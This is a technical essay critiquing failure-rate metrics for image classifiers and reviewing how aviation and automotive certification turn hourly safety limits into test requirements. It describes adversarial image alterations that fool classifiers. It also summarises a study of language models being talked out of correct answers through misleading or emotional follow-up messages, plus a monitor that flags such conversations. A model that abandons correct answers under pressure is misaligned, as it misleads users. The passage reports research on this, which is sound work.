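A good classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary images, but testers can get more failures from a small set by altering the images. Hardware engineers similarly heat a component to make it fail sooner. Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden timed a classifier's failures on altered images, and claimed that measuring failures per second takes far fewer images than measuring failures per image. This is wrong because their seconds measure processor speed instead of exposure to danger. Their method can still reject a bad classifier with little testing.

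### Failures per second of computing

Charles Meyers made the proposal in 2023, in a survey with Tommy Löfstedt and Erik Elmroth that he reprints in his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025). The three researchers say that safety standards require between 10⁷ and 10¹² test samples, too many to run after every change to the software. They propose to measure

failure rate = misclassified images ÷ total seconds taken to classify the images

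and write that this gives a precise rate "with a much smaller number of samples".

They tried it on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small black-and-white pictures of handwritten digits. For each set they trained a neural network once without protection and many times with defences meant to make it harder to fool. Some defences added noise to the training images or reduced the precision of the input, and others withheld answers in which the network had low confidence. They then ran each network on 10,000 unaltered images. They also used eight methods to alter 100 images so that the network would get them wrong. Most of these methods make small changes to the pixels. By varying the settings of the defences and the methods, they tested hundreds of combinations.

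| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.96% | 99.83% |
| Reported failures per second, unaltered images | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁴ |
| Reported failures per second, altered images, worst case | about 10⁻¹ | about 10² |

Every defence reduced accuracy on unaltered images, and none helped against all eight methods. One method caused errors on 80% of the images under a tight limit on the size of the changes, and another caused errors on nearly all of them without that limit. Altering an image took about half a second on average and ten seconds at most. The researchers concluded that the true failure rate lies between the two rows of rates in the table, and that every network they tested misses the safety standards by several orders of magnitude.

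### The same four errors in different units

An accuracy of 99.96% on 10,000 images means four errors. At the reported 10⁻⁴ failures per second, four errors would take 40,000 seconds, or four seconds per image. A modern graphics processor needs only a small fraction of a second to classify a small image of a digit, so the reported figure looks like the error rate per image, rounded and relabelled as a rate per second.

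Meyers's thesis makes the same mistake in a formula. It defines the failure rate as incorrect predictions divided by a time interval, and sets this equal to 1 minus correct predictions divided by the time interval. The second expression is correct when the divisor is the number of predictions, but with time as the divisor, it is correct only if the number of predictions equals the number of seconds. For four errors in 10,000 images over ten seconds, the first expression gives 0.4 and the second gives −998.6.

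The CIFAR-10 accuracy is also hard to believe. It implies an error rate of 0.17%, about a fifth of the 0.8% that Guo measured for the best of 66 later classifiers, so it probably doesn't measure errors on unseen images.

The proposal is still testable with the correct arithmetic. If a network takes τ seconds to classify an image and makes k errors on n images, its failure rate per second of computing is k ÷ (nτ), its per-sample error rate divided by τ. A tester can measure τ almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from k. With four errors, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 1.1 to 10.2. The table below gives this result in several units.

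| Unit | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per image | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Errors per second of computing, at 1 ms per image | 0.4 | 0.11 to 1.0 |
| Errors per second of computing, at 0.1 ms per image | 4 | 1.1 to 10 |
| Errors per hour of use, at ten images a second | 14 | 3.9 to 37 |
| Errors per hour of use, at one image a day | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

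In every row, the upper end of the interval is about nine times the lower end. Dividing by time changes the estimate but not its relative uncertainty.

The second and third rows describe the same network giving the same answers on two processors, but the failure rate is ten times higher on the faster one. The survey acknowledges in its conclusions that more powerful hardware would raise the failure rate, because the network would fail on more samples in the same time. It takes this as a sign that faster processors can't fix the network's weaknesses. That is true, but it also means that the figure can't be compared with a limit per hour of operation. The figure equals the failure rate per hour of operation only if each new image arrives as soon as the network has finished with the last. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the processor needs 1 ms for each, the processor is idle 99%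 of the time.

On a fast processor, measuring failures per second instead of per image would make a failure-free test need more images. Showing at 95% confidence that a network fails less than 10⁻¹² times per second takes 3 × 10¹² failure-free seconds. That is 3 × 10¹³ images at ten images per second, or 3 × 10¹⁵ if only computing time counts and each image takes 1 ms.

The experiment needed few images only because the altered images caused so many errors. If a network misclassifies 80 out of 100 altered images, its error rate on such images is 80%, give or take about four percentage points, and measuring this requires no timing. But this is the error rate on images altered to fool the network, and the safety standards limit how often it fails in use.

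### Thresholds per second, per hour and per year

The survey compares its results with a table of safety integrity levels in failures per second. IEC 61508 sets its limits for continuous operation in failures per hour, so the researchers had to convert them. Elsewhere in the survey, and again in the thesis, the limits appear in other units:

| Where the limit appears | As printed | Converted to failures per hour |
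|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 4, continuous mode | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 2023 survey, table, SIL 4, continuous | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² per second | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2023 survey, text, life-threatening situations | 10⁻⁹ per second | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2025 thesis, class IV | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per year | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ to 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The limits in the survey's table are close to the standard's. The researchers seem to have divided the hourly limits by 3,600 to get limits per second, then rounded down to the nearest power of ten, which makes them about three times too strict. The limit in the survey's text is far looser and would allow one life-threatening failure about every 32 years of operation, which falls in the band for SIL 1, the lowest level. The thesis prints the right numbers but gives them per year instead of per hour, which makes them nearly 9,000 times too strict.

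The survey's column for systems that act on demand has a more serious problem. It gives 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ failures per second for SIL 1, but the standard's limits for that column are probabilities per demand, 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ for SIL 1, and have no unit of time to convert. Dividing these limits by 3,600 and rounding down to a power of ten gives exactly the survey's figures, so they were probably derived this way.

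This matters for a classifier that has to act less than once a year, but not for a car's camera, because fourteen errors an hour is far too many at any SIL if the errors are dangerous. Such a classifier, with an error rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, is in the standard's SIL 3 band, provided that the test images represent the real demands. Judged against the survey's column, it would not reach even SIL 1.

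The figure of 10⁷ to 10¹² samples also depends on how often the classifier is used. The size of a failure-free test at 95% confidence ranges from 30 demands for a SIL 1 function that rarely has to act to about 10¹³ images for a SIL 4 camera that takes ten pictures a second.

### Altered images as an upper limit

Dust, lens flare, low light and failing sensors all disturb an image, and any of these might happen to resemble an alteration that fools the network. The researchers therefore propose that the failure rate on deliberately altered images is an upper limit on the rate in ordinary use, and that the rate on unaltered images is a lower limit.

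This is partly right for a single image. If a method finds the most damaging change of a given size, no accidental change of that size can do worse. But the researchers concede that none of their methods is sure to find it, so a network may resist the method and still fail on some other small change. Accidental changes can also be large. Thick fog alters a picture much more than the survey's methods do, and a kind of road sign missing from the test set is not an altered version of any test image.

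Dividing by time invalidates the argument that altered images give an upper limit on the failure rate and unaltered images a lower limit. Meyers's thesis divides errors on unaltered images by the time the network takes to classify them, but errors on altered images by the time the computer takes to alter them. Suppose a method takes ten seconds per image and fools the network every time, for a failure rate of 0.1 per second. If the same network makes four errors on 10,000 unaltered images at 1 ms each, its failure rate on them is 0.4 per second. The supposed upper limit is then a quarter of the supposed lower limit.

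Without timing the failures, the order is right but the upper limit is not very informative. An error rate of at most 80% is compatible with a network that fails every few seconds and with one that almost never fails. The researchers reply that the gap hardly matters, since both limits are far above the safety standards. They are right for a camera that runs all the time, though the unaltered images alone are enough to show this.

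### Survival models

Two further papers from the group (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) replace the single failure rate with survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live and engineers use to study how long parts last. *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* looks mainly at the network's depth (its number of layers), and *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* looks at the processor.

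Let T be the time until a failure. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is longer than t. The hazard h(t) is the failure rate at time t among the systems that have lasted until then, so that a system still working at time t fails within the next short interval Δt with probability of about h(t) × Δt. Each of the two functions determines the other:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If the hazard is a constant λ, this becomes exp(−λt), which is the formula behind the rule that a failure-free test takes 3/λ hours.

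In a Cox model, named after the statistician David Cox, each measured condition x₁, x₂ and so on multiplies the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

In an accelerated failure time model, the conditions stretch or shrink time itself:

S(t) = S₀(t/φ), where φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

If φ is 2, every system lasts twice as long as it would under baseline conditions. The modeller chooses a formula for the baseline S₀, often the Weibull distribution, whose hazard can rise or fall with time. The modeller then fits θ to the observed failure times. The fit can also use systems that had not failed when the test ended, because their failure times must be longer than the test.

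In both papers, the time to failure is the computing time a method needs to alter an image so that the network misclassifies it. The depth study covered five versions of ResNet, a common image-network design, with 18 to 152 layers. Meyers and colleagues trained them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They varied the training length, the defence and the method of alteration over tens of thousands of runs, each with 100 altered images. They fitted models to 80% of the results and checked them on the rest.

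They judged the fit in two main ways. Concordance measures how well a model ranks cases by survival time, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed probabilities of failure. These are their results on the held-back CIFAR-10 data:

| Model | Concordance | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.92 | 0.02 |
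| Log-logistic | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Log-normal | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Generalised gamma | 0.52 | 0.17 |

They chose the Weibull model for its calibration, although the exponential model scored best on a measure that penalises complexity. This casts further doubt on the 2023 proposal, because a single number of failures per second fully describes a system only if its hazard is constant. The exponential model, which assumes a constant hazard, predicted the held-back results much less well than the Weibull model.

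A high concordance is less impressive here than it would be for patients or engines. Most of the methods have to run the network repeatedly to alter an image, so the time they take depends directly on the network's speed. The models took that speed, the dataset and the method as inputs. These three inputs are enough to rank the times fairly well without any information about how robust the network is.

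### Slower networks survive longer

Deeper networks lasted longer in the depth study, but Meyers and colleagues found that this was mostly because they took longer to run. Suppose an attack needs ten runs to fool either a shallow or a deep network. If the shallow network takes 1 ms per run and the deep one takes 5 ms, the shallow one survives for 10 ms and the deep one for 50 ms. Longer training tended to raise the failure rate, and more accurate networks tended to fail sooner. No defence consistently beat the unprotected network.

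Meyers and colleagues trained one network design on three types of Nvidia graphics processor, using 1,000 trials and one fast method of altering images. A search algorithm picked training settings for high accuracy on both altered and unaltered images and a short training time. The survival models had concordances of 0.83 to 0.84 and calibration errors of about 1%. The time the network took to answer affected survival about as much as the size of the alteration did. Training time and the number of passes through the data had no visible effect.

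The type of processor changed survival times by up to about 20%, but accuracy barely differed between processors on either the original or the altered images. On the altered images, the networks were reduced to guessing on all three processors, with about 10% correct for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. Survival times were longest on the L4, a cheap processor with a third of the memory bandwidth of the V100, the usual choice in research. The researchers, who entered the network's speed into the model separately, conclude that networks trained on the L4 are more robust. They suggest that the extra numerical precision of the other processors adds only useless noise when the images have 8-bit colour. But a network that takes 20% longer to get the same share of images wrong is no safer in a car.

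Meyers and colleagues argue that the precision of a survival time depends on how finely they can measure time, whereas the precision of a test-set accuracy depends on the number of samples. They write that showing a failure rate of one in a million takes many millions of samples, while they used ten sets of 100 images and got a 1% error. But that 1% is their average error in predicting the probability that an altered image will fool the network. Knowing this probability to within one percentage point doesn't establish whether the network's error rate on ordinary images is 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹⁰.

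They didn't have precise individual failure times either, because they timed each batch of 100 images as a whole and assumed that every image took an equal share of the time. A finer clock would measure the length of the batch better, but it wouldn't show when each image failed.

### Cheap ways to reject a model

Showing that a classifier is not good enough takes far fewer trials than showing that it is. At ten images a second, the loosest SIL 1 limit allows one dangerous error in 3.6 billion images. A classifier that met this limit would have about one chance in 360,000 of making a dangerous error on 10,000 images. A single dangerous error on an ordinary test set, which takes seconds to run, is therefore enough to reject a classifier, as long as the image is realistic and its label is right.

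Altered images are useful for comparing versions of a model. Developers can run 100 of them after every software change, and a sharp rise in errors is a sign that the change has made the network more fragile. Meyers and colleagues suggest this use and compare it to the small automatic tests that programmers run on each piece of a program. The results can also help identify classes that are easy to confuse. A set this small only detects large differences, though. If one network misclassifies 50 out of 100 altered images and another misclassifies 60 out of a different 100, the gap could easily be chance. Giving both networks the same images helps. Counting errors at a fixed size of alteration and a fixed number of steps also helps, because comparing times to failure in seconds favors slow networks.

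Computing time is a sensible measure if someone is attacking the system, because the attacker has to pay for it. The depth study introduced the TRASH score, which divides the training time per image by the expected survival time. A score far above 1 means that fooling the network takes much less time than training it, and Meyers and colleagues would discard such a model as broken, as cryptographers discard a cipher that can be cracked quickly. The smallest ResNet tended to score better than the larger ones, but every version did very badly against the two simplest attacks.

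A low score does not guarantee a reliable classifier, because training time is the numerator and a developer can lower the score by barely training the network. The score also does not apply to accidental failures, because fog and dust can confuse a classifier without using any computing time.

### Life tests of hardware

The survival models come from a field where inducing failures does save testing time. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes how a satellite maker may have eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Engineers therefore test the components under harsher conditions and use the results to estimate how long they would last in normal use.

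The simplest way to make failures happen sooner is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker's example is a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, half of the bearings fail within about ten months. As with testing a classifier faster than real time, this saves only calendar time, since a typical bearing lasts about 5,000 loads at either rate. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) points out that this kind of acceleration is easy for AI because the algorithms can run at a higher rate.

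The larger savings come from raising the stress on a part, and they depend on a law that links stress to lifetime. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026) gives the two most common ones. Under the Arrhenius model, which describes the effect of temperature, lifetime is proportional to exp(b/T), where T is the absolute temperature and b is a constant for the material. Under the inverse power law, lifetime is proportional to U⁻ⁿ, where U is the stress, such as voltage. If n is 5, doubling the voltage shortens life by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, which is called the acceleration factor. Surviving four months at double voltage is then equivalent to surviving more than ten years at normal voltage. If n is really 4, the factor is only 16 and the same test represents about five years.

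Engineers can trust such a law if they understand the chemistry or physics of the failure, or if they have long experience with similar parts. Without either, Escobar and Meeker warn, a formula may fit the test data very well and still give nonsense for normal use. For example, if a classifier mislabels 10% of images at full noise and 5% at 80% of full noise, a power law and an exponential curve can both pass through these two points. At a tenth of full noise, the power law predicts an error rate of about 0.008% and the exponential curve about 0.4%, more than fifty times as high. Testers don't know enough about neural networks to tell which curve is right, or whether either applies to fog.

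Both the 2021 paper and Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count deliberately altered inputs as a form of accelerated testing. The 2021 paper adds that the key step is modeling the acceleration factor and linking the results to normal use. The Umeå experiments omit that step. Their models use results from certain kinds of alteration to predict how long a network survives those same kinds, and they measure survival in seconds of computing. Pan and colleagues name miles, task-hours and calls to outside tools as possible measures of exposure for AI systems, all of which increase with use.

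Escobar and Meeker also describe tests that overstress a product to find its weak points rather than predict its lifetime. When something breaks, engineers study the cause and change the design if the same failure could happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker consider it "very risky" to use data from these tests for predictions, and they cite a company that spent a lot of money removing a fault that would never have occurred outside the test. Altering images to cause errors is a test of this kind. A developer who finds that changing a few pixels makes a network read a 7 as a 2 still has to ask whether a camera could ever produce that image.

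### Counting time in turns

Later work on language models measures time in conversation turns, a unit that doesn't depend on processor speed. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, asked nine models 700 questions and followed each correct answer with up to eight messages meant to talk the model out of it. Some messages were misleading, and others appealed to experts or to the user's feelings. The failure time is the number of these messages sent before the model first gave a wrong answer, and a model that stayed correct through all eight counts as having survived. The data contain 36,951 conversation turns.

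Accelerated failure time models did best, with a concordance of up to 0.874. Their error in predicting survival probabilities was about half that of the Cox models. Abrupt changes between consecutive messages sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer. Li and colleagues also turned one of their models into a monitor that flags most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms.

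Surprisingly, conversations whose subject drifted more in total had a lower risk of failure. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. Part of the reason may also be that conversations without an early failure last longer and so accumulate more drift.

Each turn is one opportunity to fail, so the hazard per turn is well defined, and multiplying it by the number of turns per hour gives an hourly rate. But every follow-up message here was an attempt to cause a failure. Estimating the rate for ordinary conversations would require knowing how often real users push back like this and how often the models fail when users don't.

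## Case studies that turn an hourly target into a test requirement

Certification engineers start with the failures per hour that the rules allow and divide them up until they reach an error rate for the classifier that a developer can check on test images. This rate can be surprisingly lenient, and one published example allows a network to miss one image in ten.

### From a flight hour to a No Entry sign

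*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* sets out the whole calculation for a system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs, which mark restricted parts of an airport. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network searches the images for the signs. The paper's author, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, adapted the system from a 2024 case study by Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues.

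The pilots are already watching for these signs, so the system is an extra layer of protection. Losing the alert without the crew noticing therefore counts as a minor failure condition, which slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work. The limit for a minor condition is 10⁻³ per flight hour, a million times the limit for a catastrophic one.

Engineers divide such a limit among components with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. The 2024 study allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs missed by the network, a tenth of the 4 × 10⁻³ that the overall limit would allow for a four-hour flight. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, which halves the network's limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this a limit per flight or per taxi operation, but after the halving it is a limit per sign, so the network may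 miss one sign in 5,000.

Fault trees normally leave software out, but Pai includes the network, on the same reasoning as the urn model.

The system uses 12 images to detect each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second, and the camera has to pick up the sign from at most 85 metres away. Reacting and stopping take about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, so the system has to process about ten images a second. It confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.

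If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, added up from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that rate the system misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the budget allows.

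Requiring only five detections would allow the network to miss about 17% of images, and requiring seven would allow about 8%. The 2024 study chose five detections and a miss rate of 19%, using a different formula that Pai considers poorly justified. With those values, the binomial formula above gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the budget.

A lower threshold also makes false alerts easier to trigger. Pai assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign and concedes that ignoring false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. False alerts build up with taxiing time, even when there are few signs. Suppose the network also detected a sign in 10% of the images that contain none, again independently. About one set of 12 images in 1,850 would then trigger an alert. Ten minutes of taxiing contains 500 separate sets, so the crew would get a false warning on roughly one flight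 in four.

The permitted miss rate is high partly because the failure is minor and signs are rare, but mostly because the system votes over 12 images. If losing the alert were catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and everything else stayed the same, the system could miss only one sign in five billion. Under the formula, the network could still miss 1.6% of images, which a developer could check with a few thousand images. A strict hourly limit can therefore allow a lenient limit per image, but only if the network's errors on 12 pictures of the same sign, taken within 1.2 seconds, are independent.

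### Twelve pictures of the same sign

The three networks below all miss 10% of images on average, so a test that measures only the average would pass them all. They differ in how the misses are spread across signs.

| How the misses are spread | Signs missed |
|---|---|
| Every sign is equally hard and misses are independent | 0.005% |
| One sign in 100 is hard, and the network misses half of its images; it misses 9.6% of the others | 0.39% |
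| The network misses all 12 images of one sign in 10, and none of the others | 10% |

The budget allows the system to miss 0.02% of signs. One hard sign in a hundred is enough to raise the miss rate to nearly twenty times that, and voting does not help when a single cause spoils all 12 images. Even if glare or snow hides only one sign in a thousand for the full 1.2 seconds, the system misses at least five times as many signs as the budget allows. The average miss rate per image rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which a tester would hardly notice.

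Pai acknowledges that the images are related and that the condition for the formula "is not met". He defends the formula by arguing that it only sets the requirements, and that developers must then verify the network on realistic sequences of related images. He also argues that random failure lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. On this view, a requirement based on random failure is the worst tolerable case, and any network that meets it will also meet the safety budget.

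The argument about random failure is wrong. A network whose misses are independent is close to the best case among networks that miss 10% of images, and the network in the bottom row of the table meets the per-image requirement while missing 500 times as many signs as the budget allows. His point about verification is sound, but most of the work remains. One of his ten requirements is the original limit on missed signs, and a developer who shows on real sequences that a network meets this limit no longer needs the per-image one. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss. Airliners would meet that many signs in 30,000 flight hours. A test vehicle driven around airports could do so much sooner, provided the signs, weather and light are as varied as in real use.

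Checking only the rate per image is not much cheaper by Pai's own estimate. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of n independent samples is likely to stray from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε, the error he tolerates, is 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. The chance of a larger error, δ, is 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. Images from one approach may all succeed or fail together, so in the worst case the test needs 26,393 approaches. That is only about a quarter fewer than the roughly 35,000 needed for a failure-free test of the limit on missed signs at the same 99.9% confidence.

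Pai notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic. The usual normal approximation needs only about 7,000 images, a fifth as many, but getting from images to signs still relies on independence. He derives requirements but does not test a network against them, so the example does not show whether any real sign detector would meet the budget.

### The stop sign

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) also accounts for what happens outside the conditions a test covers. Its hypothetical example is a car's classifier that decides whether an image shows a stop sign. A dangerous failure occurs when the classifier misses a stop sign and does not mark its answer as doubtful. The probability of this must be at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence.

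The developers test the classifier on 100,000 images of stop signs from public roads in Germany. They need no images without signs, because false alarms don't count as dangerous here. A classifier exactly at the limit would miss 200 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. To keep the chance of passing such a classifier to one in 10,000, the test requires fewer than 149 misses.

The calculation treats each image as a separate trial, but the effective number of trials may be smaller. Suppose the set contains ten images of each of 10,000 signs, and the classifier always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The test then has only 10,000 effective trials, and the developers can allow at most five missed signs, or 50 missed images.

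Cars also leave the conditions for which their developers tested them. A German car may drive into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. Nobody can test every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the classifier always fails there. If p_test is the upper limit from the test and p_out is the probability that an image comes from outside the intended conditions, then

probability of dangerous failure ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

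In the example, the developers estimate p_out at 0.0005 from records of where cars have driven and how often signs have changed. This is a quarter of the budget, so the test now has to show a failure probability of at most 0.0015. The estimate of p_out rises over time.

Safeguards in the car can make up for some of this. Suppose a monitor flags 85 of about 200 dangerous misses as doubtful. Although that is over 40%, the developers can claim only 30% at 99.99% confidence. Suppose also that half of the out-of-scope driving is abroad, and that a GPS check catches 99% of the driving abroad. The last column of the table below allows for wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images and assumes that, at worst, every wrong label hides a dangerous miss.

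| What the calculation includes | Failure probability the test must show | The same, with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor that flags 30% of dangerous misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| A GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Each row also includes everything in the rows above it. With test results only, the wrong labels cut the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64.

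The two worst-case assumptions set a floor on the estimated failure rate that more test images cannot lower. If 0.2% of the images in use came from outside the intended conditions, or 0.2% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect score would not meet the target. This is manageable at 0.002, but a target of one failure in a million would require both figures to be some two thousand times smaller. Better labelling might achieve that for the labels, but Kläs and colleagues say that p_out usually depends partly on expert judgement, and an expert would probably struggle to justify a figure below one in a million.

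They also give no credit for software that tries to recognise unfamiliar images in general, for much the same reason as the National Academies, and recommend it only as a last line of defence. A GPS check is different because developers can estimate how often cars cross the border.

The 0.002 is a probability per image, and the example does not derive it from an hourly limit. If a car met one stop sign an hour and a missed image meant a missed sign, it would fail dangerously about once in 500 hours, 200 times as often as SIL 1 permits. Meeting SIL 1 would then depend on other safeguards, such as a map of stop sign locations.

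Besides the numerical target, Kläs and colleagues want developers to argue separately that they have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. They accept a looser target for a warning about a risk people already tolerate, since a warning that often fails to appear can still be better than none. The No Entry alert is one such warning, as long as pilots don't start relying on it.

### From single frames to system failures

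The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, studied the same conversion in two joint projects. One covered a camera system that guides small aircraft to a runway, and EASA (2020) concluded from it that traditional safety assessment works for neural networks "with some adaptations". *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the other, which covered a system that spots nearby aircraft.

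The approach starts with a limit on the network's average error on new images, which is the error measured during development plus a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows. The engineers use this limit to estimate how often the network makes each kind of mistake, such as overlooking an aircraft. They then work out how these mistakes affect the tracker. The network processes one image at a time, and conventional software such as the tracker, which engineers already know how to analyse, handles everything that depends on time.

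The tracker is essential because small error rates add up. If a network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each frame wrong, independently of the others, and runs at ten frames a second, it has a 45% chance of getting at least one frame wrong in a minute. If any wrong frame could cause an accident, the system would be useless. The landing system therefore filters its position estimates over time, which according to EASA prevents error probabilities from building up exponentially. For the analysis, EASA cites a report on a year-long study, including flight tests, that Daedalean carried out for the FAA.

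Standard filters, however, assume that errors in different frames are uncorrelated and average out to zero. Cima and colleagues describe two cases. In one, the network fails on a particular image but would succeed if a single pixel changed, so the next frame is a fresh trial. In the other, the network is working in conditions that are hard or that its training data barely covered, and an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely. They want developers to improve the data for such conditions and to check the average error separately for different parts of the operating conditions.

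This is more careful than assuming independence, but it only finds weak spots in the parts that developers think of checking. For confidentiality, the public version of the report leaves out the fault tree and the analysis of how the network's errors pass through the tracker, so outsiders can't check whether the error rate per frame supports the system's failure probability.

The public version does include the list of failure conditions, which shows how much the target depends on the network's role. Cima and colleagues rate a silent failure to report another aircraft on a collision course as hazardous if the system only advises a pilot, and as catastrophic if it flies the aircraft itself. On the scale for large airliners, the allowed failure rate drops from 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure to 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, although the network and its error rate per frame are the same.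 The hazardous rating assumes that pilots keep looking out for traffic as carefully as they did without the system.

They are also sceptical of relying on a separate monitor to catch the network's mistakes. Recognising a dangerous situation can be as hard as the original task, so the monitor may need the same kind of proof as the network. Even a perfect monitor would show only that the system detects its failures, not that it does its job. Kläs and colleagues partly avoid this problem by crediting their monitor only with the share of misses it caught in a test, but that share holds only for the test's conditions.

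### European guidance in 2025 and 2026

EASA set out a worked method for these conversions in a March 2024 concept paper, as advance notice of what it expects from applicants. It asks them to choose performance measures that conservatively estimate how often each kind of failure will occur. They then add a margin for unseen data and calculate how later processing changes the result. If the margin is too large, they can constrain training further or change the system's design. They must also look for conditions in which errors concentrate and find a remedy, such as changing the design or limiting use.

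The concept paper warns that the limits on a network's error are averages, which applicants should take into account. A footnote adds that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. Applicants who use two components to back each other up must check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. Once the system is in service, applicants must also record data that show whether the assumptions about operating conditions still hold.

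Binding requirements are still in preparation. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. It sets general standards, which a second proposal will adapt to individual areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. In June 2026 EASA released a new version of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation, including operations with no human present.

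In the 2024 version, EASA said that it would at first accept only applications whose machine-learning components stay below the two highest development assurance levels, the grades of rigour that aviation assigns according to how severe a failure would be. It promised to revisit the limit after gaining experience. The No Entry alert, whose loss is a minor failure, would be well within the limit, but a network whose failure could be catastrophic would exceed it.

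## Simulation and extrapolation from near-failures

Ordinary testing can't show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours, so engineers try to learn more from each run. They can simulate dangerous situations much more often than these occur in real use and correct for the difference afterwards. They can also measure how close a system comes to failing and use the near misses to estimate how often it will fail. Both methods rely on an assumption in place of some of the trials, and they reduce the number of trials needed by a factor of anywhere from less than 3 to about 100,000.

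### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, a tester draws n situations from a mix in which dangerous ones are common, and estimates the failure probability as

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ fᵢ × P(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if the system fails in situation xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. P(xᵢ) is the situation's probability in real use, q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test, and the ratio P(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ) is called the weight. If a situation is a thousand times more common in the test than in real use, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

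Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and that an automated car crashes in 20% of these cases and never otherwise. It then crashes on two trips in a million, so a plain simulation needs about 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. If the tester instead simulates a cut-in on half of the trips, 1,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Weighting each crash by 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, to correct for the extra cut-ins gives an estimate of 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The precision is about the same with 50,000 times fewer trips.

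The result is misleading if the car also crashes in situations that the test doesn't make more common. Suppose it also crashes on one ordinary trip in 100,000, perhaps because it misreads a shadow. The true rate is then six times as high, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the test includes only 500 ordinary trips, so there is a 99.5% chance that none of them ends in a crash and the tester reports 2 × 10⁻⁶, give or take 10%. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, over 150 times too high. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester usually runs the test once.

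Ordinary trips still need as much testing as before, so importance sampling saves trials only for dangers that the tester knows how to produce.

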